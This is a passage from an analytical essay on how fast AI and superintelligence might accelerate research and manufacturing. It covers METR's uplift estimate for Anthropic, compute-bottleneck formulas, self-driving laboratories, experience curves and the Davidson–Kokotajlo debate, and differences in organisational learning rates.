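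*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the data, and falls to 1.4 if other companies' models are included. The index also consists largely of tasks with clear answers. METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but outsiders can't check this because, according to METR, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks too, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

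METR compared Anthropic with its own past, so the baseline is a leading company rather than an ordinary one. METR measured progress per year, and the doubling could come from learning more per experiment, running more experiments or having more labour to write code. The published figures don't separate these causes.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a smaller study, compared how much two models help people on a single task. Participants spent eight hours making a training program run faster, with help from either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to do as well as those with Opus 4.6 did in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The study doesn't show how much either model helps compared with working alone.

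### How a company can speed up without an inventive AI

AI could double a company's pace even though it can't invent a decent training method, because the company still employs people who can. Suppose AI does nine-tenths of the researchers' work 50 times as fast as they did, but can't help with the remaining tenth, which includes the best ideas. The work then takes 0.1 + 0.9 ÷ 50 = 0.118 of the original time, so the researchers are about 8.5 times as fast.

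Their results don't arrive 8.5 times as fast, because they have to test their ideas on a limited number of chips. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses this to work backwards from METR's figure. (Ajeya Cotra works at METR but was not involved in the assessment.) Models improve because companies train them with more computing power and because researchers find better algorithms. If each used to contribute half of the progress and only the second has sped up, researchers must now be improving algorithms three times as fast for total progress to double. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra says two to three times. She then assumes that labour and computing power are equally important for finding better algorithms, so that

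progress in algorithms = √(research labour × computing power for experiments)

Making progress two to three times as fast with the same computing power requires four to nine times as much labour. Cotra thinks it may now require around ten times as much, because researchers find the easy improvements first and the rest take more work. Anthropic's staff informally estimate that AI makes them about 12 times as productive.

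The researchers in the example, who are 8.5 times as fast, would improve algorithms √8.5, or about 2.9, times as fast. Total progress would then be nearly twice as fast ((1 + 2.9) ÷ 2). An AI could therefore fail Epoch AI's test completely and still account for METR's result. It could also do well on *TasteVal*, where combining and tuning known techniques is enough to beat the experts. The tests also used different models. Epoch AI's main results are for Sol and Fable 5, which are older than Opus 5.5, and Anthropic uses models internally that it hasn't released.

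### Computing power as the limit

Cotra's square root is a guess at how well labour can replace computing power. A million AI researchers could make rapid progress with the chips a company already has if labour replaces computing power easily, but most of them would be waiting for a free chip if it hardly does so at all.

Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. An elasticity of zero means that extra labour is useless without extra computing power, and an elasticity of one gives formulas like Cotra's. A common general formula, for two inputs that are equally important at the start, is

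progress = (½ × labour^ρ + ½ × computing power^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1 ÷ elasticity

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity from a decade of data on four AI companies. They got about 2.6 with one model and about zero with a second, which accounts for realistic experiments getting more expensive as the companies' best AIs get larger. The forecaster Ryan Greenblatt uses a formula between these extremes, in which progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45. Tadepalli (2026) adopts the same formula in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*.

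The table shows how many times faster algorithms would improve if labour increased and computing power stayed the same. It includes an elasticity of 0.5 as an intermediate case between zero and one.

| Assumption | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| Whitfill and Wu, elasticity 2.6 | 4.6 | 35 |
| Greenblatt's formula | 3.5 | 13 |
| Cotra's formula | 3.2 | 10 |
| Elasticity 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
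| Whitfill and Wu, elasticity 0 | 1 | 1 |

With an elasticity of 0.5, even unlimited labour could only double the pace. If METR is right that AI has roughly doubled Anthropic's progress, and if computing power for experiments hadn't grown any faster than before, this would be good evidence against the bottom two rows.

Tadepalli doubts the second condition. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy more computing power for their experiments, since they would otherwise waste much of their time. If AI quadruples labour and the company quadruples computing power to match, progress becomes four times as fast under Greenblatt's formula. The extra labour alone would have made it only 2.1 times as fast. Allowing for this, Tadepalli attributes less than half of Anthropic's acceleration to AI. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power for training doesn't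 explain the acceleration, but that claim doesn't cover computing power for experiments.

The formulas treat an AI researcher as extra labour, but a researcher who chooses better experiments also gets more out of each chip. *TasteVal* measures this effect. Under Greenblatt's formula, making experiments 2.3 times as efficient has the same effect as 2.3 times the computing power, so it would speed up progress by a factor of 2.3^0.45, or about 1.45. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation because it assumes the trend will continue and applies to research on far more than one chip.

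Labour probably can't replace equipment as easily in physical experiments as in AI research. A chip can switch from one experiment to another within seconds, while someone has to make the parts for a pump test. AI researchers can also try many ideas on small models first, but many materials and medicines have no equally cheap version to test.

### Self-driving laboratories

Some laboratories already let software choose their physical experiments. In a self-driving laboratory, people set the goal and what the software may vary, such as the ingredients of a glue and the temperature at which it sets. A robot makes a few samples and an instrument measures them. The software fits a statistical model to the results. The model predicts the result for every untested recipe and estimates how far off each prediction might be. The software picks the most promising recipe, the robot makes it, and the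 new measurement improves the model. This repeats until the glue is good enough or the budget runs out.

A recipe with a lower predicted score can be more promising if its prediction is less certain. Suppose the strongest glue so far scores 52. The software predicts 50 for one new recipe, with a standard deviation of 2, and 46 for another, with a standard deviation of 10. The first has a 16% chance of beating 52 and the second has a 27% chance, so the software may well choose to test the second. Engineers call this approach Bayesian optimisation.

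Researchers usually measure how much AI helps by the acceleration factor, which is the number of experiments a reference method needs to reach a given result divided by the number the AI-guided method needs. If random selection takes 120 experiments to find a good enough glue and the AI-guided method takes 20, the acceleration factor is 6.

That is the median in the published literature, according to *Benchmarking self-driving labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025). The factor tends to be larger when there are more things to vary. This makes sense because random search does badly in such problems. If only a tenth of the range of each setting works, a random recipe succeeds one time in ten with one setting, but one time in 1,000 with three.

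Individual results vary widely. Gongora and colleagues (2020) used a robot arm and several 3D printers to look for plastic structures that absorb a lot of energy when crushed. Their system needed almost 60 times fewer experiments than testing a regular grid of designs. Rohr, Stein and colleagues (2020) tested several kinds of software on sets of 2,121 catalysts whose performance they had already measured. At best, the software was 20 times as fast as random choice, but in some cases it was considerably slower than random choice because it didn't suit the goal.

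Software with an acceleration factor of 6 needs a sixth as many tests as random search, but engineers don't choose pump designs at random. If they already need only a third as many tests as random search, the software would halve the number they run. A sixfold cut would reduce the pump's 20 rounds to between three and four, which is almost enough to finish in a tenth of the human team's time.

*Bayesian reaction optimization as a tool for chemical synthesis* (Shields et al., 2021) offers a more useful comparison, between software and 50 chemists. The chemists played an online game in which they searched for the best of 1,728 possible sets of reaction conditions, running five experiments at a time. They did better than the software in the first batch, because they knew chemistry and the software started with random guesses. By the third batch, the software was ahead on average. It therefore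 learned more per experiment than the chemists did, but its advantage was much smaller than a comparison with random search would suggest. The game also gave everyone a complete list of options, and this kind of software does best when it has one.

Robots also allow more experiments per week. A mobile robot at the University of Liverpool carried out 688 experiments in eight days while looking for a better catalyst (Burger et al., 2020). It found a mixture six times as active as the ones it began with. In 2025, a team at North Carolina State University got at least ten times as much data as earlier systems of the same type by changing the mixture continuously as it flowed past a sensor. Earlier systems had waited for each reaction to settle before measuring it. People came up with this improvement, and a superintelligence could presumably think of many more.

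Running experiments faster is of little use if the laboratory misreads the results. In 2023, researchers at Berkeley reported that their robotic A-Lab had made 41 new materials in 17 days, out of 58 it attempted. Other chemists reviewed the data and argued that none of the materials was new. They said the software had misinterpreted many of the X-ray measurements and that some of the samples were known compounds. As in Epoch AI's test, people had to check the AI's findings, this time from physical experiments.

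### Language models in the laboratory

Conventional self-driving laboratories can only search options that people have listed. A language model can suggest new options, including ones from unrelated papers, so it might also help with problems where nobody knows which options to list.

*Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that GPT-5 improved a standard procedure for joining pieces of DNA and putting them into bacteria. GPT-5 proposed changes, scientists at the company Red Queen Bio tested them and returned the results, and the final version produced 79 times as many successful copies from the same amount of DNA. Most of the gain came from concentrating the bacteria before they took up the DNA. This shows that a model can learn from real experiments, but an expert might also have improved the standard procedure a lot. The new procedure also doesn't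 make each round of experiments much shorter, because the bacteria still have to grow overnight.

A larger project with the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory to reduce the cost of making a protein without living cells. Over six rounds, robots tested more than 36,000 mixtures, and the best reduced the cost by 40% compared with the previous published record (OpenAI, 2026, *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis*). The comparison was with leading experts, but they hadn't tested anything like 6,000 mixtures per round, so the result mainly shows the value of more experiments per week. To find out how much GPT-5's choices contributed, somebody would have to give the same robots to a human team or ordinary optimisation software.

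Work that OpenAI did with Retro Biosciences in 2025 is better evidence of more learning per test. A small model trained on biological data redesigned proteins that turn adult cells back into something like stem cells. More than 30% of its versions of one protein beat the natural one in the first screen, while conventional screens typically succeed less than 10% of the time. That is more than three times the usual success rate per test, though a whole project wouldn't necessarily take a third as long.

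In other projects, AI has mostly saved thinking time. FutureHouse, a non-profit laboratory, built a system called Robin that proposed an existing glaucoma drug, ripasudil, as a treatment for a common cause of blindness. Robin read the literature, suggested experiments and analysed the results, while people did the laboratory work. The project took about ten weeks, but no other team attempted the same task for comparison. It is therefore evidence that AI can make research labour cheaper and quicker, but it doesn't yet show that AI is a better experimenter. The tests were done in cells, so they can't show whether the drug helps patients.

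Instructions aren't always enough for someone to carry out an experiment. In a randomised trial in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted a series of biology procedures, some with AI help and some with only the internet. About 5% of the AI group and 7% of the internet group completed the core sequence, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Newer models may give better instruction, but the trial is a reason not to assume that inexperienced people can easily put an AI's knowledge into practice.

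*GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports the most recent result, in which general-purpose models designed proteins to bind to particular targets, as many medicines do. The models used reasoning and computer code, and specialised biology models helped supply sequences and choose candidates. Laboratory tests found evidence of binding for all five targets, and about 11% of the designs bound, according to UA.News's summary of a report in *Nature*.

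GPT-6's result is far better than designers could achieve a few years ago, when fewer than one design in 100 usually worked, but it doesn't appear to be better than that of the best specialised software. RFdiffusion, from the University of Washington, achieved 19% on its own five targets in 2023, and a later program called BindCraft averaged 46%. These figures come from different targets, so the comparison is only rough. GPT-6's result is impressive mainly because GPT-6 is a general-purpose model, which could use the same abilities on problems that have no specialised software.

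At a success rate of 11%, a laboratory that tests 20 designs has a 90% chance of finding at least one binder, assuming each design is equally likely to work. At 0.1%, it would have to test about 2,300 for the same chance. That is more than a hundred times as many tests, but they may take only slightly longer, because a well-equipped laboratory can test thousands of designs in a single round. Better designs save that laboratory a lot of money, and save a smaller one several rounds. Both would then have to find out whether the protein works in animals and people, where each round takes much longer.

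## Learning by producing: would superintelligence change the experience curve?

Once a pump works, somebody still has to learn to make it cheaply. Workers find quicker ways to do each step, and engineers replace parts that take too long to fit. In the 1930s the American aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright noticed that every time aircraft production doubled, the labour needed for one more aircraft fell by 20%, according to *Towards a Theory of Modular Natives* (2026).

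Wright's law turns this into a formula:

unit cost = first-unit cost × (cumulative output)^(−*b*)

Cumulative output counts every unit made so far, and *b* measures how steeply cost falls. Each doubling of cumulative output multiplies cost by 2^(−*b*), so cost halves every 1/*b* doublings. If *b* is 1/3, which is close to Wright's figure, cost falls by 21% per doubling and halves every three doublings. If the first pump costs $1,000 to make, the eighth costs $500, the 64th costs $250 and the 1,000th costs $100. Halving that to $50 would take another 7,000 pumps.

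Engineers use the law even for products that nobody has mass-produced. For instance, *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026) applies it to the magnets and lasers of future fusion power stations.

The law seems to count against a one-year forecast, because it ties learning to how much a factory has made rather than to how well anyone thinks. But a superintelligence might learn more from each robot it makes. Kokotajlo has argued with Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, about how that would change the curve.

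### How many doublings?

In Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Davidson and Rose Hadshar examined how quickly the growth of a robot economy would accelerate. If robots become twice as easy to make, the same factories can make twice as many, so Davidson and Hadshar collected estimates of how many doublings it takes to halve the cost of various products. The last column below shows what has to double in each case.

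| Sector | Doublings needed to halve cost | What doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 1 to 2.5 | Output |
| Chemicals | 1 to 10 | Output |
| Energy | 2 to 10 | Output |
| Other industries, mostly electrical | 2 to 5 | Output |
| Robots | 1 | Output |
| Agriculture | 2 to 10 | Research |
| Whole economy | 3 | Research |
| Computer chips (Moore's law) | 0.2 | Research |

They concluded that robots would probably need one to five doublings of cumulative production to halve in cost, meaning that cost would fall by 13% to 50% per doubling. The fast end looks optimistic. *Towards a Theory of Modular Natives* gives the usual range across industries as 5% to 30% per doubling, which corresponds to 2 to 14 doublings. The one-doubling figure for robots comes from the investment firm ARK Invest, which doesn't provide its raw data. "Hardware" here means electronic components such as transistors and memory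 chips, which may be a poor guide to motors and gears.

The figure of 0.2 for chips measures doublings of research effort, not of cumulative output. If it referred to output, cost would halve whenever cumulative output rose by 15%, which would be astonishing. One commenter on the essay couldn't trace the figure and suggested that about two doublings would be more normal. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) found that doubling the density of a chip now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s, which means research effort has doubled just over four times. By the paper's figures, chips improved by about 21 doublings over the same period, so each one took about 0.2 doublings of research.

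The figure of 3 for the whole economy has the same origin. Bloom and colleagues calculated it by comparing productivity growth (about 1.5% a year) with the decline in each researcher's contribution to it (about 5% a year). Forethought acknowledges in a footnote that these figures are about research, and assumes that research on robots would double whenever the number of robots does. That assumption may be reasonable, but it is separate from Wright's law. For chips, the commenter's guess of two doublings of output fits the hardware row well.

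Davidson told another commenter that the essay assumes AI that only matches the best humans. The essay's range of one to five doublings therefore doesn't cover what a superintelligence would do.

### A head start or a steeper curve

Kokotajlo argued in the comments that superintelligences should need fewer doublings than people to halve cost, because they learn faster and need less hands-on experience. This would mean a larger *b* in the formula.

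Davidson's intuition was that *b* would stay the same. Suppose a superintelligence learns ten times as much as people do from each robot it makes. It then learns as much from 1,000 robots as people would from 10,000, so its costs are lower. But to double what it has learned, it still has to double the total number of robots it has made. So it gets a one-time cost reduction, and after that each doubling lowers cost by the same percentage as it would for people. Davidson said that if people would have to reach 100 billion robots before the number could double every month, a superintelligence would have to reach only 10 billion.

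With *b* at 1/3, learning ten times as much per unit cuts cost to 10^(−1/3), or 46%, of human producers' cost at the same output, which is equivalent to a head start of 3.3 doublings. If superintelligence instead doubled *b* to 2/3, cost after ten doublings would be about 1% of its starting level, compared with 10% for human producers. They would need 20 doublings to reach 1%, or about 1,000 times the AI's output.

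Kokotajlo replied with a thought experiment in which mediocre ten-year-olds with wealthy parents set up a robot company. If lower intelligence meant only a one-time penalty, they would eventually match Tesla's quality and price, perhaps after making ten times as many robots. He evidently found this hard to believe. He also bet that data on car companies would show somewhat different slopes for each company.

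Davidson thought the children might never make a working robot, or might stop learning while their robots were still enormously expensive. He accepted that companies' slopes could differ for a while, because companies start with different technology and learn different amounts per unit, but he expected the slopes to converge over a long enough run.

He then objected that a permanently steeper slope would make the superintelligence's advantage keep growing as it produced more. If *b* doubles, the advantage grows in proportion to output. The superintelligence learns as much from 10 units as people would from 100, or ten times as much per unit, and as much from 1,000 units as people would from a million, or 1,000 times as much per unit. Davidson could see why a better learner might have a large advantage, but not why that advantage should keep growing.

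Kokotajlo answered that this happens when the weaker learner hits a plateau. If the children can't get the price below a certain level however many robots they make, the ratio between them and Tesla eventually becomes infinite. He added that the ratio is also extreme whenever engineers get something right the first time that others could achieve only by trial and error. Modern engineers with physics and precise measurements could build a rope bridge that carries 100 men on their first attempt. An ancient society might have needed about 1,000 failures, with some bridges breaking and others using too much rope.

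The children show that a fixed multiplier can't describe every difference in ability. It doesn't follow that *b* keeps rising with intelligence among producers who can already make a working robot. The bridge is a better example, but the engineers' success on it depends on earlier experience. Other people had loaded ropes until they broke and worked out how forces spread through a structure. A superintelligence would inherit that knowledge, but today's robot companies already have it. To build new robots as reliably as engineers build rope bridges, a superintelligence would need a better theory of wear and assembly than anyone has now. Boeing's engineers also had excellent theory, but the 787's wing joint still surprised them.

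In reply, Davidson agreed that the ratio could become extreme if humans hit a plateau and superintelligence didn't, although he described this as one curve with a ceiling for humans rather than two different slopes. He also liked the point about modern science. People had learned the scientific method through a lot of trial and error, and it then made all their later learning more efficient. He said a superintelligence might find similar improvements in how to develop technology, and so learn perhaps 10,000 times as much as people. The gain could come all at once or gradually, in which case it would look more like a steeper curve.

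Kokotajlo changed his view less, but he stopped insisting on a steeper curve. He ended up confident that some combination of steeper curves and repeated one-time gains would make an industrial explosion significantly faster. Their initial disagreement was not large, as Kokotajlo had guessed that Davidson expected events to go two to four times more slowly than in *AI 2027*.

### The first few doublings

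A superintelligence would probably take over factories that people had already been running, so it would start partway down the curve. Suppose people have made 100,000 robots when it takes charge, and it learns ten times as much from each new robot as people would. It would then learn as much from the next 100,000 as people would from a million. Adding the 100,000 that people had already learned from makes 1.1 million, so total learning would increase 11-fold while total output doubled.

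The table compares this one-time gain with a doubled slope. Costs are percentages of the cost at the takeover.

| Doublings since the takeover | People | Ten times the learning per unit | Doubled slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79% | 45% | 63% |
| 2 | 63% | 32% | 40% |
| 3 | 50% | 24% | 25% |
| 4 | 40% | 19% | 16% |
| 10 | 10% | 4.6% | 1.0% |

Davidson's one-time version is better for the superintelligence until cumulative output has grown ninefold, which takes a little over three doublings. In that version, cost falls by 55% in the first doubling, 29% in the second and 24% in the third, and later reductions approach the old 21%. Anyone who measured the curve over the first three doublings would conclude that it had become steeper, so the two versions would be hard to tell apart.

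If Davidson's 10,000-fold advantage came all at once, it would lower costs more than doubling the experience curve's slope would, until output had grown about 10,000-fold. So for the first year or two, the size of the gain matters much more than whether the slope changes permanently. Nobody has a good estimate of that size. The slope would matter more for forecasting how cheap robots eventually become.

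Some costs may not fall at all. Suppose a robot costs $100,000 to make when the superintelligence takes over production, and $10,000 of that is for materials that experience can't make cheaper. After ten doublings, each robot would cost people about $18,900 to make and a superintelligence with a doubled slope about $10,900. The superintelligence's advantage would be less than twofold, instead of the tenfold it would be if all costs fell with experience. It might find cheaper materials, or its robots might make mining cheaper, but either would take further learning.

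### Where the slope comes from

Knowing why cost follows this kind of curve helps us judge whether intelligence could change *b*. One explanation is that some problems come up far more often than others. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) defines experience as the set of situations a learner knows how to handle, and derives the curve from how often each situation occurs. When there are many rare situations, the result is a power law, the type of curve Wright found.

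Suppose one fault appears in every thousandth robot and another in every millionth. If human engineers have to see a fault ten times before they can fix it, they will need about 10,000 robots for the first fault and 10 million for the second. An AI that has to see each fault only once will need about 1,000 and one million. Its advantage is tenfold both times, as Davidson expected, because it still has to wait for the rare fault to appear. If it can predict the rare fault from the drawings, roughly as in Kokotajlo's rope bridge example, it doesn't have to wait at all, and its advantage could keep growing with output.

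*The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (McNerney, Farmer and colleagues, 2009) offers another explanation. In its model, a product consists of many parts, some of which depend on others. An engineer picks a part at random and redesigns it along with the parts that depend on it, which gives each of them a new random cost. The engineer keeps the change only if the total cost of those parts falls.

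In the simplest version there is one part, and its new cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. After *t* attempts, the average cost is 1 ÷ (1 + *t*). Progress slows because the chance that a new version will be cheaper equals the current cost. At a cost of 0.5, half of all attempts succeed, and at 0.01, only one in 100 does. If each change affects three parts, their new costs have to be low at the same time. Halving the cost then makes success eight times less likely instead of twice, which gives a *b* of 1/3. More generally,

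*b* = 1 ÷ (difficulty of improving a part × design complexity)

Design complexity is the number of parts that a change to one part affects, if that number is the same for every part. If the number varies, the parts that improve most slowly determine the slope of the experience curve.

Both positions are consistent with the model. If a superintelligence makes ten attempts for every one that people make, it gets a head start, but the slope stays the same. For extra attempts alone to double the slope, the number of attempts per robot would have to keep rising with output, reaching a total of a million attempts over the first 1,000 robots. That is possible only if most attempts are simulated. But a superintelligence could also redesign the robot so that changing the wrist doesn't affect the elbow. Halving the design complexity would double *b*.

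Human engineers can design modular products too, and some already have. *Towards a Theory of Modular Natives* credits solar panels and similar modular products with faster cycles of learning. To gain an advantage, a superintelligence would therefore have to make robots much more modular than good human designers would. It might manage this, but it would have to weigh simplicity against performance, since a joint designed to be independent of its neighbours is often heavier or weaker.

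### Does making more cause costs to fall?

The argument so far has assumed that output causes learning, but the history of solar panels suggests that something else also lowers costs. *Towards a Theory of Modular Natives* reports that solar panels had a learning rate of 20% per doubling of production, that production doubled about every three years, and that cost fell by 90% in a decade. At that pace, production would double 3.3 times in ten years, which should cut cost by only 52%. Either output grew faster than this or costs fell for other reasons as well.

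Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested Wright's law on 62 technologies, including beer and transistors. They fitted six formulas to the data up to a given past year and checked how well each predicted later costs. Wright's law did best, but a general form of Moore's law, under which cost falls by a fixed percentage each year however much anyone produces, did almost as well. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) later found the same small difference.

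The two laws perform alike because output usually grows at a steady rate. Suppose the cost of a motor falls by 10% a year purely because other industries produce better materials, while cumulative output doubles every two years. Cost will fall by 19% per doubling, just as it might if the factory were learning from its output. Nagy and colleagues found that production had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case, so they couldn't separate the two explanations using their data.

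The two laws would give very different predictions during an industrial explosion. If AI-run factories doubled cumulative output six times in one year, Wright's law would predict that the motor's cost would fall to 28% of its starting level, while Moore's law would predict a fall to only 90%. Which law is right hardly matters for ordinary forecasts, but a one-year forecast that relies on cheap robots could depend on it.

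The Second World War is the closest thing to a test of whether experience itself lowers costs. The army ordered planes and trucks because it needed them, not because they had become cheap, and production rose enormously before falling again. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, used this rise and fall to separate the effect of experience from that of time. Ford's production of the M-20 armoured car, for example, reached 400 a month in September 1943 and dropped sharply by the spring, but the hours needed per car continued to fall. This suggests that Ford was benefiting from accumulated experience rather than from the size of its current production run.

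They estimated both effects with three sets of American data.

| Data | Fall per doubling of output | Doublings needed to halve cost | Share of the total fall that comes with time alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of labour for aircraft, ships and vehicles | 14% | 4.6 | 33% |
| Unit costs of more than 500 products | 4% | 18 | 60% |
| Prices in military contracts | 7% | 9 | 54% |

Lafond and colleagues conclude that experience and time mattered about equally. Experience seems to cut costs, but by less than a simple experience curve suggests. A standard regression on experience alone, using the same labour data, gives Wright's 20% per doubling. Only the labour figure in the table falls within Forethought's range of one to five doublings, although the estimate for contract prices is imprecise.

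Evidence from wartime factories may understate how much experience can improve production, because those factories mostly made fixed designs. Boeing built 6,981 B-17 bombers but froze the design after the first 134. A superintelligence could revise a robot's design as it learned, but each revision would interrupt production unless the factory were flexible enough to make several versions.

Investment in equipment also explains some of what looked like learning. The shipyards that built Liberty cargo ships became famous for how quickly their workers improved. When the economist Peter Thompson collected better data on the yards' equipment, he found that this investment explained most of the gain in output per worker. A superintelligence would need to acquire equipment too to make similar gains.

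Applying lessons from production also takes time. If a factory makes a million robots in a week and changing the production line takes a month, lessons from making the first robots can't improve any of the rest of the million. Wright's law doesn't include this delay, which has rarely mattered because human firms' output takes months or years to double. If output doubled much faster, the lessons might be applied too late to improve much of it, however quickly a superintelligence learned them.

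### If research does much of the work

Some of the fall in cost that appears to come from experience is due to deliberate research. The wartime study couldn't measure how much because monthly research spending for each product wasn't available, so evidence from chemical companies is more helpful on this question.

Lieberman (1984), in *The Learning Curve and Pricing in the Chemical Processing Industries*, studied 37 products and found that costs depended on the industry's cumulative output and investment rather than on time. This conflicts with the wartime results, but output and time rose together more closely in his data, which makes their effects harder to separate. He also found that differences in the learning curve's slope between products were linked to how much companies spent on research. The slope therefore seems to depend on more than the product itself, which gives some support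 to Kokotajlo.

In *What's Experience Got to Do With It?* (2000), Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen studied a single large company, using detailed cost and research records for 221 speciality chemicals and conversations with staff. Costs followed experience most closely for the chemicals on which the company had carried out specific projects, particularly research into the manufacturing process. Production experience had generally neither prompted nor informed this research.

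They explain the connection with output through incentives. Suppose a change to the process would save $1 per unit and cost $100,000 to develop. It is worth developing for a product that will sell a million units, but not for one that will sell 10,000. Companies expect to sell more of the products they have already sold a lot of, so they do more research on those products and reduce their costs. The result looks like learning by doing even if the factory workers have learned nothing.

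This is one company, and chemical plants may differ from robot factories. But if robots are similar, Wright's law mostly reflects how much research human companies found it profitable to do. A superintelligence wouldn't have to wait for a million sales to justify a project, because its research labour would be cheap. It could also start research before production began. Funk and Magee (2014) studied technologies before they reached the market and found significant progress without any commercial output. Kokotajlo would then be right that costs could fall much sooner than the curve suggests, though mainly because of extra research rather than extra learning from each robot.

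Davidson's caution would still apply, because research has diminishing returns too. The equation that Bloom and colleagues use gives a rough idea of how strong they are:

yearly growth in productivity = constant × research effort ÷ productivity^β

For the whole economy, β is about 3, so each doubling of productivity makes further growth eight times harder. If research effort suddenly increased 1,000-fold, the equation implies that productivity would be 3.6 times as high after one year and 7.7 times as high after ten. Nearly two-fifths of the ten-year gain would come in the first year, which would support a forecast of fast progress. But the equation can't be trusted this far beyond the data, since with the β of 0.2 for chips, it predicts that chips would become nearly two billion times better in a year.

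It also treats research effort as a single quantity, when most research on manufacturing needs equipment as well as thought, such as a real production line on which to try a new welding method. Suppose labour can replace equipment as easily as it replaces computing power in Greenblatt's formula for AI research. With the same equipment as before, 1,000 times the labour would then produce only 45 times the research effort, and productivity would rise by 44% in the first year instead of 3.6-fold. Growth of 44% would still be about 30 times the normal rate.

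## How much faster the best human organisations learn

Companies with the same machines and textbooks learn at very different speeds. Physics is the same for all of them, so the gap between the best and the rest shows how much skill and organisation can achieve. If that gap is large, a superintelligence could probably learn faster still. But if even the best companies need many years, some of the delay may be impossible to remove with skill.

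### Same work, different pace

Researchers often describe an experience curve by its progress ratio, the share of unit cost that remains after cumulative output doubles. *Treating Progress Functions as a Managerial Opportunity* (Dutton and Thomas, 1984) collected 108 of these ratios from field studies. The most common value was 81% or 82%, close to Wright's figure, but the ratios ranged from about 55% to over 100%, where costs rose with experience. Changes in wages and materials probably explain some of the extremes.

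Even moderate differences in the ratio greatly change how much a company must produce to halve its cost. A company with a ratio of 70% halves its cost by the time cumulative output has grown about fourfold. At 82% it needs elevenfold growth, and at 90% nearly a hundredfold. The gap in time is much smaller if cumulative output doubles every year, with the three companies halving their costs in 1.9, 3.5 and 6.6 years.

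Many of those ratios come from different products, which may differ in how easy they are to improve. Pisano, Bohmer and Edmondson (2001), in *Organizational Differences in Rates of Learning*, avoided this problem by studying 16 hospitals that were all learning the same new heart operation. Surgeons worked through a small cut instead of splitting the breastbone, which required much closer coordination with the rest of the team. Across 660 operations, teams got faster with experience, but how quickly they did so varied significantly between hospitals. According to INFORMS's *Teamwork Characterizes Surgical Teams That Are Faster Learners of New Procedures* (2001), a hospital with less experience than its rivals could still do better if it made fuller use of the experience it had.

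This supports Kokotajlo's view, against Davidson's, that better learners have steeper learning curves. But the hospitals averaged only 41 operations each, or a little over five doublings of experience, so the study can't show whether the slopes would have converged later, as Davidson expects.

Two factory studies suggest very different amounts of room for faster learning. *Toward an Understanding of Learning by Doing* (Levitt, List and Syverson, 2013) followed a car plant that had just started making new models. Defects per car fell by about 70% in the first eight weeks. A superintelligence could have prevented a lot of defects, but it would have sped up the improvement by only a few weeks. *Small Steps for Workers, a Giant Leap for Productivity* (Hendel and Spiegel, 2014) studied a steel mill that doubled its output over 12 years with almost the same equipment. New investment and a bonus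 scheme explain part of the gain, and much of the rest seems to have come from small adjustments, such as changing how scrap enters the furnace. If a batch takes about an hour, the mill had around 100,000 chances to learn in that time, so a more attentive experimenter could probably have doubled output much sooner.

### Thousands of tests a year

Online companies run more experiments than anyone else. In an A/B test, a company shows two random groups of users different versions of a page, then compares what they do. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where experts from 15 online platforms agreed that platforms with over ten million monthly users run from 10,000 to more than 100,000 experiments a year, most lasting three days to three months. A company that runs 25,000 two-week tests a year has nearly 1,000 in progress at any time.

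Most tested ideas fail. *A/B Testing Intuition Busters* (Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer, 2022) gives rough estimates of the share that are real improvements: 33% at Microsoft as a whole, 15% at its search engine Bing, 10% at Booking.com, Google Ads and Netflix, and 8% for Airbnb's search. Somebody at each company thought these ideas were worth testing, so there is plenty of room for better research taste. Where only 10% of ideas work, perfect taste would produce ten times as many improvements from the same number of tests, and perhaps bigger ones.

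The companies also misjudge which ideas deserve a test. In 2012 a Bing employee suggested a small change to how the site displayed ad headlines. Managers gave it a low priority, and it waited more than six months before an engineer ran a test, which took far less time. Revenue rose by 12%, or more than $100 million a year in the United States alone.

Low success rates also make test results less reliable. Kohavi and colleagues calculate that when only 10% of ideas work, about 22% of apparent improvements are false, even with properly designed tests. A better judge of ideas would therefore waste fewer tests and draw fewer wrong lessons.

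It is less obvious why a test at a large company needs a week or more. Suppose 3.7% of visitors to a shopping site buy something, and the company wants to detect a relative change of 10% in that rate. Kohavi and colleagues estimate that it needs about 41,600 visitors per group. A site with 1,000 visitors a day would take 83 days to fill two groups, but one with a million would take only two hours.

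Extra days often add surprisingly little precision. Li and Yu (2024), in *Setting the duration of online A/B experiments*, compared the uncertainty of a result after *T* days with the uncertainty after one day, and derived the formula

uncertainty after *T* days ÷ uncertainty after one day = √(1/*T* + *ρ* × (*T* − 1)/*T*)

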